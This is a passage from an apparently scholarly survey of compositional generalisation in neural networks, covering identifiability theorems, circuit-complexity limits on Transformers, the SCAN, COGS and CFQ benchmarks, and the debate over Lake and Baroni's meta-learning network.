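Like several earlier measures, this one also gives its best score, the lowest c, to the code for coloured shapes that conveys nothing, Code C. Each object has only two parts, so all three codes have the same graph and differ only in c. If we count changed parts in the object and changed digits in the code, the smallest possible c is 1 for Code A and 2 for Code B, where changing the shape flips both digits. For Code C, c can be arbitrarily close to zero.

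### When some combinations determine the rest

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, ask which training combinations are enough to determine all the others. They assume that the data come from a function of the form

f(z) = C( φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K) )

where zₖ describes part k, the component function φₖ processes that part alone, and C combines the results. In their running example, an image contains two small shapes called sprites. Each component function draws one sprite from its position, shape, size and colour, and C lays one drawing over the other.

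The simplest case is addition, in which three coloured shapes determine the fourth:

f(blue square) = f(blue circle) + f(red square) − f(red circle)

For Code A, this gives 10 + 01 − 00 = 11, which is correct. For Code B, adding digit by digit gives the digits 1 and 2, which don't form a possible message. But if the learner knows that Code B combines its parts by exclusive-or, the same three messages give the correct answer, 10. The learner therefore needs the right composition function as well as the right examples.

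The theorem covers continuous quantities and more complicated ways of combining them. It guarantees that a model will be correct on all test combinations under these conditions:

- The model uses the same C as the data and fits the training data perfectly.
- Every value of every part in the test also occurs in training (compositional support).
- Training shows each part in enough different settings to determine its component function (sufficient support).
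- The functions are smooth, and the model's components match the true ones for at least one training example.

Sufficient support matters when parts interact. If one sprite hides another, the training images must together show every pixel of the hidden sprite. Formally, for each value of part k, there must be training examples for which the sum of the derivatives of C with respect to φₖ has full rank, so that any change to the component changes the output for at least one of them.

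Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with networks that received the properties of two sprites and had to draw the image. An ordinary network had no built-in composition function, while a compositional one drew each sprite separately and then combined them. They used R² to measure the accuracy of the drawings over all combinations.

| Training images | Network | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | ordinary | 0.93 |
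| One sprite always in a standard form | ordinary | −0.50 |
| One sprite always in a standard form | compositional | 0.95 |
| Some positions never shown | compositional | 0.90 |
| Sprites so similar that parts stay hidden | compositional | 0.59 |

The negative score means the ordinary network did worse than always drawing the average image, even though it fitted its training images well. When some positions were missing, the compositional network failed in exactly those positions. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, since a version with transparent sprites violated the sufficient support condition and still scored 0.98.

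This definition has a trivial case, in which C is the whole function f and the components return their inputs unchanged. The theorem still holds, but a learner given C has then already been given f. The more of f that C contains, the less the theorem explains. Wiedemer and colleagues consider a known C realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in music, but not for language.

### Networks that have to learn how to combine

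*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that ordinary networks can sometimes generalise without a built-in composition function. Each task combines up to K modules from a set of M. In the main experiments, a module is a weight matrix, and adding the chosen matrices produces a small network whose outputs the learner must reproduce.

Their definition of a compositional family of tasks excludes two trivial cases. Different choices of modules must give different tasks, which rules out the equivalent of Code C. The length of the shortest program for combining K modules must also grow more slowly than exponentially with K, which rules out a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination.

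With 16 modules and up to three per task, large enough networks achieved an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 on held-out tasks. This was true for all six ways of specifying the task, including a written instruction and a set of examples. Success still required the training tasks to include every module and not to keep any group of modules entirely separate from the rest.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, whereas memorising every task would require exponential growth. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution, but the experiments suggest that it often does, at least when the modules combine by addition.

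### Rules that apply at any depth

These results concern a limited number of parts, but grammatical rules can apply repeatedly. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) defines structural generalisation over expressions of unlimited depth. Given a finite set of values and a finite set of operations on them, a system has structural generalisation if it correctly evaluates every expression that can be built from them.

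Wei's example is a fragment of English with the words "true" and "false" and the constructions "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". One sentence in it is "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". The innermost phrase, "it is not the case that false", is true, so the "both" phrase is true, which makes the whole sentence true.

Computer scientists classify such problems by the circuits that can solve them. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. In NC¹, the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Evaluating Wei's sentences is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, and computer scientists generally assume that some of those problems lie outside TC⁰.

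A Transformer that answers immediately can't go beyond TC⁰. Letting it write out intermediate steps (chain of thought) removes this limit in principle, since suitable weights would let it simulate any computer, but it may not be able to learn such weights. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised learner that sees all correct chains of thought up to some length and chooses a simple Transformer that fits them. It proves that, with a fixed vocabulary, this learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer chains only for problems in TC⁰. Wei concludes that a pure Transformer can't learn structural generalisation.

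The conclusion depends on the assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, and on an idealised learner that may not resemble real training. The theorem implies that the learner will fail at some lengths beyond the training range, but not necessarily at those just beyond it. Not every set of rules leads to a hard problem. If exclusive-or is the only operation, as in Code B, the value of an expression depends only on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and that problem is in TC⁰.

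Kraus and colleagues also found that the idealised learner can get around the limit and learn to simulate any computer if each memory location has its own label and the chain of thought records only changes in value. The number of labels has to grow with the problem, so Wei objects that the method no longer meets the requirement of finite means. But a finite number is enough for any fixed maximum length. Similar formatting improved the answers of pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the tasks Kraus and colleagues studied.

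Whether compositionality requires unlimited depth is debatable. Wei notes that nesting in natural language rarely exceeds five levels and that people struggle with three levels when one clause sits in the middle of another. An unaided person would therefore not meet the definition. Wei answers that a rule has no natural stopping point, and that existing benchmarks already test deeper nesting than people use because these tests are meant to measure competence rather than human performance.

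A program with hand-written rules satisfies the definition easily, so Wei argues that the interesting question is whether a system can learn the rules from data. Wei uses this distinction to explain why parsers with built-in semantic rules outscore pure Transformers on tests of new sentence structures. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Wei leaves open whether the tasks in those tests are outside TC⁰.

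Wei also argues that no finite benchmark can show that a Transformer has learned the rule, since a function in TC⁰ could match the rule on every test item. That is correct, but no finite test of any system can establish a rule with infinitely many consequences. Wei's result gives a specific reason for doubt about Transformers. The result doesn't cover models that repeat internal steps on vectors instead of writing tokens, and Wei considers it an open question whether those models could do better.

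### When the evidence leaves a rule open

A model can't reliably learn even a simple rule if the training data don't determine it. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) gives an exact test of whether they do, in a small artificial setting. The paper's model represents each entity as a point and each relation as a movement between points. To learn that relation r leads from a to b, it adjusts the vectors until a + r = b.

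Suppose the relations are "one block east", "one block north" and "one block diagonally", where a diagonal step is the same as a step east followed by a step north. The model might learn that b is east of a, that c is north of b, and that q is diagonal from p. It knows examples of all three relations, but nothing connects the diagonal step to the other two. One more fact, that c is diagonal from a, settles the matter:

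(a + east − b) + (b + north − c) − (a + diagonal − c) = east + north − diagonal

Each bracket is zero if the model has learned the corresponding fact, so if it has learned them all, the right-hand side must be zero. Rydel proves that the data determine a rule exactly when some weighted sum of the training facts produces the rule in this way. If no such sum exists, the model can fit all the facts perfectly and still get the rule wrong.

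For rules that the data do determine, Rydel's theory predicts how long learning takes. The error in a rule is a sum of components that shrink at different rates:

error at time t = Σ aₖ ζₖ e^(−λₖt/τ)

Here ζₖ is the initial error in component k, aₖ is how much the rule depends on that component, and τ sets the overall time scale. The rate λₖ is higher when the training facts constrain the component more strongly. This formula applies to the simplest model, which learns each vector directly. For deeper models, which compute the vectors by multiplying several matrices, Rydel solved the equations numerically.

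In simulations of 200 artificial worlds with 16 rules each, at least 98.8% of the predicted learning times were off by no more than 25 passes through the training data. In another experiment, the data initially did not determine one of the rules. Adding one linking fact raised accuracy on unseen combinations to 77% for the simplest model and 100% for the two deeper ones, while models that continued training without it stayed at 11% or below.

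A single fact can also connect two separately learned maps. Before learning that fact, the models correctly answered at best about one of 80 questions across the two maps. Afterward, they answered between 78 and 80 on average. In most of these worlds, the models temporarily lost some facts they had already learned.

Failure on a held-out test can therefore mean that the model needs more training or that the data don't determine the answer. Success is also ambiguous, because a model may happen to learn the intended rule rather than another that fits the data equally well. Rydel's test can separate these cases only because the model is linear and the relations combine by addition. As in Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem, the form of the composition function is known in advance.

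### How far the assumptions hold for large models

The theorems are difficult to apply to large language models. Usually only the developers know exactly what the training data contain, so it is hard for others to check which combinations the data cover. These models also don't fit their training data perfectly, and their composition function is unknown. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the theory to hidden modules that a language model would have to discover, but its guarantee still requires data sufficient to identify them.

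Experiments support the emphasis on coverage. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small Transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings, such as sorting the letters or finding the most common one. Accuracy on new sequences fell as each operation's positions and neighbours differed more from those in training, even when the models learned to write out intermediate results. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) likewise reports that seeing every subtask wasn't enough when the training set was small, and that coverage of pairs of instructions helped explain success.

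Pruthi and colleagues also found that a new sequence of operations can compute a function already seen in training. For example, sorting a string before finding its most common letter doesn't change the answer. When the test contained no sequences equivalent to those in training, models trained only on final answers fell to near-zero accuracy. The criterion was strict, since two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output for just 1% of inputs. Still, the result suggests that these models had learned what whole sequences do rather than how to carry out the steps. Adding equivalent sequences to the fine-tuning data also helped Llama 3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, predict the output of programs.

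In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B attempted tasks that required two-step programs. Given 64 attempts, it solved 25.1% of the tasks whose final operation had appeared in one-step training programs, and 13.2% of the others. We would expect this difference if familiarity with the parts helps. But operations that need several computed inputs couldn't appear in one-step programs, so the unfamiliar operations may simply have been harder.

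## Compositionality as success on new combinations

The theorems about generalisation give the conditions under which training data determine the right answer for a new combination. Under the behavioural definition, a system is compositional if it gives that answer, regardless of how it works internally.

The best argument for this view is that people posited compositionality to explain this kind of success. Carnap used the principle to design artificial languages for science, not as models of ordinary speech. Russin and colleagues describe how it became a hypothesis about people after Chomsky, and later Montague, began to apply formal logic to natural languages. Theories based on learned associations struggled to explain how speakers understand new sentences, while tacit knowledge of compositional rules explained it well. If a system generalises as people do, we therefore have the same evidence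 that it is compositional as we have for people.

Some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, doubted that any observation could show whether a speaker uses rules or a memorised list. Evans thought that introducing a new name into the toy language would show which one the speaker uses. This test requires no access to the speaker's internal states, so it works for networks as well as people. It also doesn't require choosing a composition function or a distance between vectors.

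The definition applies to learners rather than codes. A learner that has to work out the fourth message in Code B from the other three may fail only because it never tries exclusive-or, which reflects the learner more than the code. In Code C the message is easy to predict, but a learner will fail if it instead has to identify which object a message describes.

### Five tests

Hupkes and colleagues turned five ideas associated with compositionality into tests, using an artificial task in which each input lists operations to perform on strings of letters. For example, "remove_first" discards the first of two strings and "echo" repeats the last letter of a string, so the answer to "echo remove_first D K, E F" is E F F. The task has no exceptions or idioms, but its inputs match English sentences in length and depth of nesting.

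The systematicity test withholds particular pairs of operations from training. The training data include "swap", which exchanges the first and last letters, and "repeat", which writes a string twice, but never "swap" applied directly to "repeat". The model must then produce C B C A B A for "swap repeat A B C". The productivity test uses longer inputs than any in training.

The substitutivity test applies the algebraic definition's substitution test to a network. Hupkes and colleagues add artificial synonyms, as if English had a second word for "twice", and check whether replacing a word with its synonym changes the model's output. In the easier version, both words occur equally often in similar inputs, while in the harder version, one word occurs only in very short inputs.

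The localism test checks whether a model works out the smaller parts of an expression first. In arithmetic, 14 − (2 + 3) has the same value as 14 − 5, so a system that evaluates the bracket separately should give the same answer to both. The test compares the model's output for a whole expression with its output when experimenters make it process the parts one at a time.

Overgeneralisation is the tendency to apply a rule where it doesn't hold, as when children say "goed" instead of "went". Hupkes and colleagues put exceptions into the training data and measured how often the models gave the answer the rule predicts. These answers are wrong, but they count as evidence that the model has learned a rule.

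The table shows 2019 results for three kinds of network. The scores for substitutivity and localism measure whether two outputs agree, not whether they are correct.

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test items | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, easier version | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
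| Substitutivity, harder version | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The Transformer was right on 92% of ordinary items, but its answers matched its own step-by-step answers only 54% of the time. This suggests that it often reached correct answers without evaluating the parts first. However, the training inputs never gave an operation a string of more than five letters, and intermediate results can be longer, which may explain some of the disagreement.

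Whether a compositional system should pass all five tests is also debatable. Localism is controversial for natural language, where the surrounding sentence often determines what a phrase means, and the global version of the principle doesn't require localism. Hupkes and colleagues say they are testing components of compositionality rather than defining it, and they don't combine the scores into a single number.

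### How SCAN and COGS divide their data

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN and split its commands between training and testing in several ways. The table gives the best average accuracy of any recurrent network they tested.

| Division | What is new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Particular commands, with similar ones in training | 99.8% |
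| Length | Answers of 24 to 48 actions, after at most 22 in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

In both of the last two divisions, the training data include one command only by itself. But unlike the action for jumping, which appears only in the answer to that command, the action for turning left also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network is trained on examples of how it fits into longer sequences.

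Even the successful networks made strange errors. One answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni point out that it is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second.

A network trained on "jump" only in isolation arguably has no basis for treating it like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with eight added commands and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to use the word, but they needed far more examples than a rule would require. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation, so even a high score might be weak evidence of it.

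COGS, the benchmark for mapping sentences to logical formulas, includes 18 lexical types of generalisation and three structural ones. In a lexical type, a familiar word appears in a familiar sentence pattern where it hasn't occurred before, such as when a noun seen only as a subject in training appears as an object. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) calls this "smart template filling". In a structural type, the sentence pattern is new. For instance, Wei notes that training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, while test sentences have three to twelve.

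*COGS* (2020) reported near-perfect scores on ordinary test sentences and poor scores on the new combinations. Structural types were much harder than lexical ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) found that many kinds of network could handle the lexical types, but the structural types required parsers designed around sentence structure. On structural types, Wei cites accuracies of 40.6% for Transformers and 70.8% for systems with built-in syntactic knowledge.

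### Measuring how new a combination is

In SCAN and COGS, the designers decide by hand what kind of novelty to test. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed to measure novelty instead. Their benchmark, CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, people and companies, which a model must translate into database queries. A set of 443 rules generated the questions and queries, and each question's record lists the rules that produced it.

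Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. A good test should use the same atoms as the training set, in similar proportions, but very different compounds. They measure the difference between the two sets with

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The divergence is 0 if all the shares are equal and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, because whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often.

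Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" If the atoms are the words and question patterns, each atom has the same share in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. For simplicity, we count only pairings of a question pattern with a verb as compounds. No pairing occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum is 0 and the compound divergence is 1.

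Now suppose that a tenth of the questions in each set use the other set's pairings. The atom divergence is still 0. In training, two pairings have a share of 0.45 and two have a share of 0.05, and in the test set these shares are reversed:

1 − 2(0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) − 2(0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.15

With α = 0.5, the result would be 0.40. So a few training examples of each compound are enough for the test to count as fairly familiar.

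The calculation weights compounds differently to avoid counting overlapping ones twice. An algorithm then searches for divisions that maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or less. For CFQ, it reached a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for a division by query length.

In 2019, three networks, including a Transformer, scored over 97% on random train-test splits of CFQ and under 20% on splits with maximum compound divergence. On SCAN, their accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%. Across splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11% to 22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question, such as the adjective "female".

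These results are good evidence that divergence measures something that was hard for those networks. But the behavioural definition still requires choosing the parts. Keysers and colleagues know the atoms only because they wrote the rules that generated the data. Ordinary text has no record of such rules, and a different set of rules for the same questions would give different divergences.

### Newer models on the old benchmarks

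Specialised methods have largely solved parts of these benchmarks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that many of these methods achieve near-perfect accuracy on SCAN and COGS, but that they either add training examples or change the architecture in ways that nobody has shown to work on a larger scale.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two general-purpose language models of modest size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on each benchmark in two ways. The first was supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct answer token by token. The second started with supervised training, then let the model generate whole answers and rewarded only those that were entirely correct.

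| Model and training | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | CFQ, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 11.9% | 69.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama, with rewards | 18.5% | 71.5% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen, supervised | 18.4% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen, with rewards | 22.7% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 80.5% |

CFQ accuracy is thus about four times its 2019 level, while accuracy on longer SCAN commands is about the same as in 2017. On "turn left", both models scored below Lake and Baroni's best small recurrent network, although the training set-ups may differ too much for a strict comparison. The rewards helped on every benchmark, but when Fu and Liu let the models make many attempts at each item, supervised training did about as well as training with rewards. So the supervised models could often produce the right answer but ranked a more familiar pattern above it.

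There seem to be no scores on these benchmarks for the strongest models of late 2026, and it isn't clear what such scores would show. A model that can write long working programs would presumably handle "jump twice" easily. But *COGITAO* (2025), which introduces a set of visual puzzles, points out that a test of new combinations only makes sense relative to a known training set, and the developers of frontier models don't disclose theirs. SCAN has also been public since 2017, so the models may have been trained on its test items.

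Tests that get gradually harder partly avoid this problem, since a tester can always generate longer items. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gave six models artificial logic problems that needed 4 to 32 steps, with 30 problems at each depth. All six became less accurate as depth increased. GPT-4o was close to guessing by 8 steps and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 20. A much smaller model that had been trained on such problems was 40% accurate at 28 steps. Only one of the six matched it, Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger. The six didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and long problems test the ability to avoid errors over many steps as well as composition. Still, we would not expect the accuracy of a system that simply applies a rule to depend so much on training and depth.

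### Learning to compose through practice

The most disputed result of this kind comes from Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a network on many tiny languages instead of one large one. Each language has its own hidden grammar, with four words for colours and three for operations. The network receives 14 examples from a language and a new instruction, and must produce the correct sequence of colours. After training on 100,000 such languages, the researchers freeze the network's weights and test it on languages it has not seen.

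Lake and Baroni also gave one of the test languages to 25 people. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" alternates two colours, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. Participants had to work out from examples like these that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green. The examples stayed on the screen, so participants didn't need to memorise them.

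| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translate each word as one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that keep the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network was a standard Transformer with 1.4 million parameters, very small by current standards. Its figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled according to the probabilities the network assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

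The network's errors resemble human errors partly because of how it was trained. Lake and Baroni replaced some correct answers in the training data with human-like mistakes, at about the rate they had observed in people. A version trained without these mistakes predicted the participants' responses less well. A symbolic model given the grammar and the same biases predicted them about as well as the network trained with the mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a network can match people on this task, but not that people lack explicit rules.

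A variant of MLC also improved results on the standard benchmarks. Its error rate was 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" split and 0.87% on the lexical types in COGS, compared with 99.27% and 6.08% for the same architecture without meta-learning. But MLC failed on every item in SCAN's length split and in the three structural types in COGS. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to a lack of productivity, which they regard as largely separate from systematicity.

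Many researchers saw MLC as an answer to the long-standing objection that neural networks can't be systematic. *Explainability Through Systematicity* quotes Smolensky, who proposed tensor product representations, as calling MLC a "breakthrough". If MLC's success comes from practice on many small tasks, large language models might get similar practice from ordinary text. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that these models show compositional generalisation when they learn from examples in a prompt, although it is less clear why training to predict the next word should produce this ability.

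### Three levels of evidence

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (November 2026) argue that accuracy on held-out languages is weak evidence for this conclusion. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- Benchmark evidence is accuracy on test items produced in the same way as the training items.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing one feature at a time, such as the length of an instruction, and checking whether the system still applies the rules.
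- Grammar-level evidence requires recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that it predicts the network's answers.

They tested MLC at the first two levels, with Transformers and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Such tests can show that a system fails to apply rules, but by the researchers' own standard, even perfect results wouldn't prove that it applies them.

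At the first level, their retrained Transformer was right on 95.2% of new instructions in the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. In 178 of these languages, the three operations had a combination of rule forms that also occurred in training. A rule form specifies such things as how many arguments an operation takes and how it arranges them. Another 21 languages combined familiar forms in new ways, and only one contained a form that was absent from training. The network therefore mostly had to assign new words and colours to a familiar kind of grammar. Easy instructions also raised the average. When an operation joined two phrases that could each contain several words, the Transformer's accuracy was 74.0%.

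At the second level, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as instructions grew from two to eight tokens, all lengths within the training range. The LSTM's fell from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both networks could still reproduce at least 99% of the examples they had been given, so forgetting those examples doesn't explain the decline. Accuracy also declined when Willkomm and colleagues changed only the length and kept the grammar and the examples the same. At nine tokens, one more than the longest training instruction, the Transformer's accuracy was 16.3%.

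Length was one problem, and the way words were divided between phrases was another. For seven-token instructions that used a reversing rule, the Transformer was right 74% to 78% of the time if one of the two reversed phrases was a single word, but only 36% to 51% of the time if both were longer. A system that had learned to swap whatever is on either side of a word shouldn't be so sensitive to how many words are on each side.

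Willkomm and colleagues also changed the rules themselves. When they paired a familiar kind of operation with an output arrangement that had appeared in training only with other kinds of operation, the Transformer scored 95%, almost the same as on fully familiar rules. When they changed something that all the training grammars shared, such as the position of the operation word or the number of arguments, both networks scored between 13% and 45%. The examples demonstrated the new rule equally often in each case. In another test, the examples implied that "dax" stood for blue followed by yellow. The networks reproduced all the examples correctly, but when asked for "dax" alone they gave a single colour, which had been the correct form of answer for every colour word in training.

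The most striking failure involved two rules, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps their order. Willkomm and colleagues gave the Transformer instructions that applied the reversing rule, then the other rule, then the reversing rule again, and it got none of them right. They then tested the inner and outer parts of each instruction separately, replacing the inner expression in the outer part with plain colour words that had the correct meaning. The Transformer answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases. It also correctly answered every instruction of the same length that used the reversing rule three times, so length can't explain the failure. For 80.5% of the mixed instructions, it gave the answer that would have been correct if all three rules had been the reversing one.

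### The reply open to Lake and Baroni

Lake and Baroni had already said that MLC should succeed only when a new language resembles those in training, though the individual instructions can be new. Willkomm and colleagues accept that this explains the collapse beyond eight tokens and the failures on unfamiliar rule forms. They argue that it doesn't explain the decline between two and eight tokens or the failure on chains, because those lengths and rule forms all fall within the training range.

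The disagreement depends on what counts as resembling the training data. Willkomm and colleagues count any language or instruction within the limits of that data as similar. Lake and Baroni could reply that frequency matters too. In training, 69.3% of instructions had two to four tokens and 76.5% used at most one operation. Long instructions and mixed chains were therefore comparatively rare, and a network will do worse on what it has been trained on less.

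This reply explains the results but considerably weakens the original claim. If the network must practise mixed chains before it can handle them, its knowledge of the two rules isn't what allows it to combine them. The effect of extra examples supports this interpretation. A Transformer trained with 15 examples per language fell from 88% to 41% accuracy when it was tested with 40 examples instead of 25. More evidence about the rules should help a system that infers rules, unless the longer input itself causes problems.

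Lake and Baroni's stronger reply is that they claimed MLC is as systematic as people, not perfectly systematic, and their participants also made errors on about a fifth of the instructions. Nobody has yet tested people on the mixed chains or the unfamiliar rule forms. If people also failed on them, the results would count against MLC as a model of ideal rule-following but not as a model of human behaviour. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't compare MLC with people.

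Training on a wider variety of languages might also remove the failures, or it might merely move them to longer or less common chains. Willkomm and colleagues suggest testing this directly. They cite a related result with visual puzzles, where removing demonstrations of two-step combinations from training reduced accuracy on three-step combinations from 87% to 21%.

### Whether a test score can be the property

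Wei objects that defining compositionality by a test confuses the property with its measurement, since a model may have learned only a substitute for the rule that gives the same answers on the test items.

On SCAN, MLC's network would count as almost perfectly compositional if compositionality were simply accuracy on the "jump" split, but the same kind of network would not count as compositional at all if it were accuracy on the length split. Reaching a single verdict requires explaining why one test matters more than the other, and that explanation needs an idea of compositionality that doesn't come from either score.

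A behaviourist can reply that compositionality is a disposition to answer correctly across all possible combinations, and that each test score reflects only a sample of them. If a substitute for the rule gives different answers on some inputs, a better test can reveal the difference. Willkomm and colleagues found such a difference without looking inside the network. If a substitute agreed with the rule on every possible input, the behaviourist would see no reason to call the system less compositional than one that used the rule.

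This is a good answer for anyone who only needs the system to be right. It is less satisfactory for explaining why the system is right, which was the reason for positing compositional rules. If "compositional" just means "successful on new combinations", calling a system compositional doesn't explain its success. A behaviourist could give up the explanatory claim, or could treat the tests as evidence of compositionality rather than as its definition, but the second option requires a separate account of what compositionality is.

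## Do compositional representations lead to compositional behaviour?

If scores on new combinations are evidence of compositionality rather than its definition, it matters how closely they reflect the structure of a system's representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected a close connection. They explained systematicity, as Vegner and colleagues point out, by claiming that related thoughts, such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", have the same parts in the same kind of structure, so any process that handles one can handle the other.

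A network that worked this way would handle a new combination in two steps, either of which could fail. It would first build a vector for the combination from its parts, as it does for familiar combinations. Its later layers would then use that vector as they use familiar ones.

Vegner and colleagues distinguish representational systematicity, a property of internal states, from behavioural systematicity, a property of answers. If a test really requires systematic behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer from a network's success that it has systematic representations. A network that succeeded without them would refute their argument. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may lack systematic representations or be unable to use them.

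It is also hard to know whether a test is well designed. ReCOGS, a 2023 revision of COGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the logical formulas and separated the effects of length from those of nesting. The formulas kept their meanings, but the same models did much better on new sentence structures. Some of the failures on COGS therefore came from the format of its formulas.

### Homomorphism error

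The most direct claim of a link comes from An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. Their homomorphism error measures how far a network departs from the homomorphism equation:

homomorphism error = average of d( Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂) )

Here Φ maps an expression to the network's vector for it at a particular layer, ∘ joins two expressions, d is the squared distance, and ⋆ is an operation fitted to the data. Tree reconstruction error is computed with the best-fitting vectors for the parts, whereas homomorphism error uses the network's own vectors. An and Du fit three kinds of operation (a linear map, a bilinear map and a small neural network) and average the errors.

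They trained small Transformers on commands like those in SCAN and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 actions. To make learning harder, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve relating accuracy to this error had an R² of 0.73. The error for sequences joined by "then" hardly changed.

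In another experiment, An and Du added the modifier error to the training loss. This lowered the error (p = 0.00011) and raised accuracy on the new commands (p = 0.023).

However, the way An and Du calculate the error makes it partly trivial. The vector for "jump twice" should be whatever the network itself produces for the phrase. Instead, they define it as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice":

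h(jump twice) = ½ h(jump) + ½ h(twice)

In the training experiment, the operation ⋆ receives both vectors on the right-hand side, so it can reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network has learned and even if it is untrained. Any remaining error reflects how well ⋆ has learned to average them, and the network can reduce this error by making all its vectors smaller.

The general formula for modifiers is less trivial because ⋆ has to predict the average from the vector for "jump" alone. But this mainly tests whether the vector for "twice" is predictable. In a Transformer that vector depends on the preceding words, so random words would make it harder to predict even if the network composed perfectly. The formula for sequences gives ⋆ both parts and again uses their average as the target, which may be why noise had so little effect on it.

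The R² of 0.73 therefore shows that noise affects both quantities, and accuracy varied by only five percentage points. The training result is more interesting because An and Du changed the error directly. However, they compared the penalty only with ordinary training, so a penalty unrelated to composition might have helped as much.

### Predicting errors from angles

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong without running it on them. They start from the idea that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the vectors for some concepts must point in similar directions. An ideal decoder could still separate the concepts perfectly if few were active at once, but they propose that real networks decode imperfectly and confuse concepts whose vectors are close together.

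Suppose one concept has the vector (1, 0) and another has (0.8, 0.6), and the network detects each by taking an inner product. When only the first concept is present, the detector for the second already reads 0.8. If the vectors were at right angles, it would read 0. Lu and colleagues measure this overlap with

compositional interference = maxᵢ (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where a₁ to aₙ are the vectors relevant to a combination. The two vectors in the example score 0.8/2 = 0.4.

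Small Transformers trained on SCAN were more likely to fail on commands whose words had high interference. This was true for every model whose overall accuracy was neither very low nor almost perfect, and differences in command length didn't explain it.

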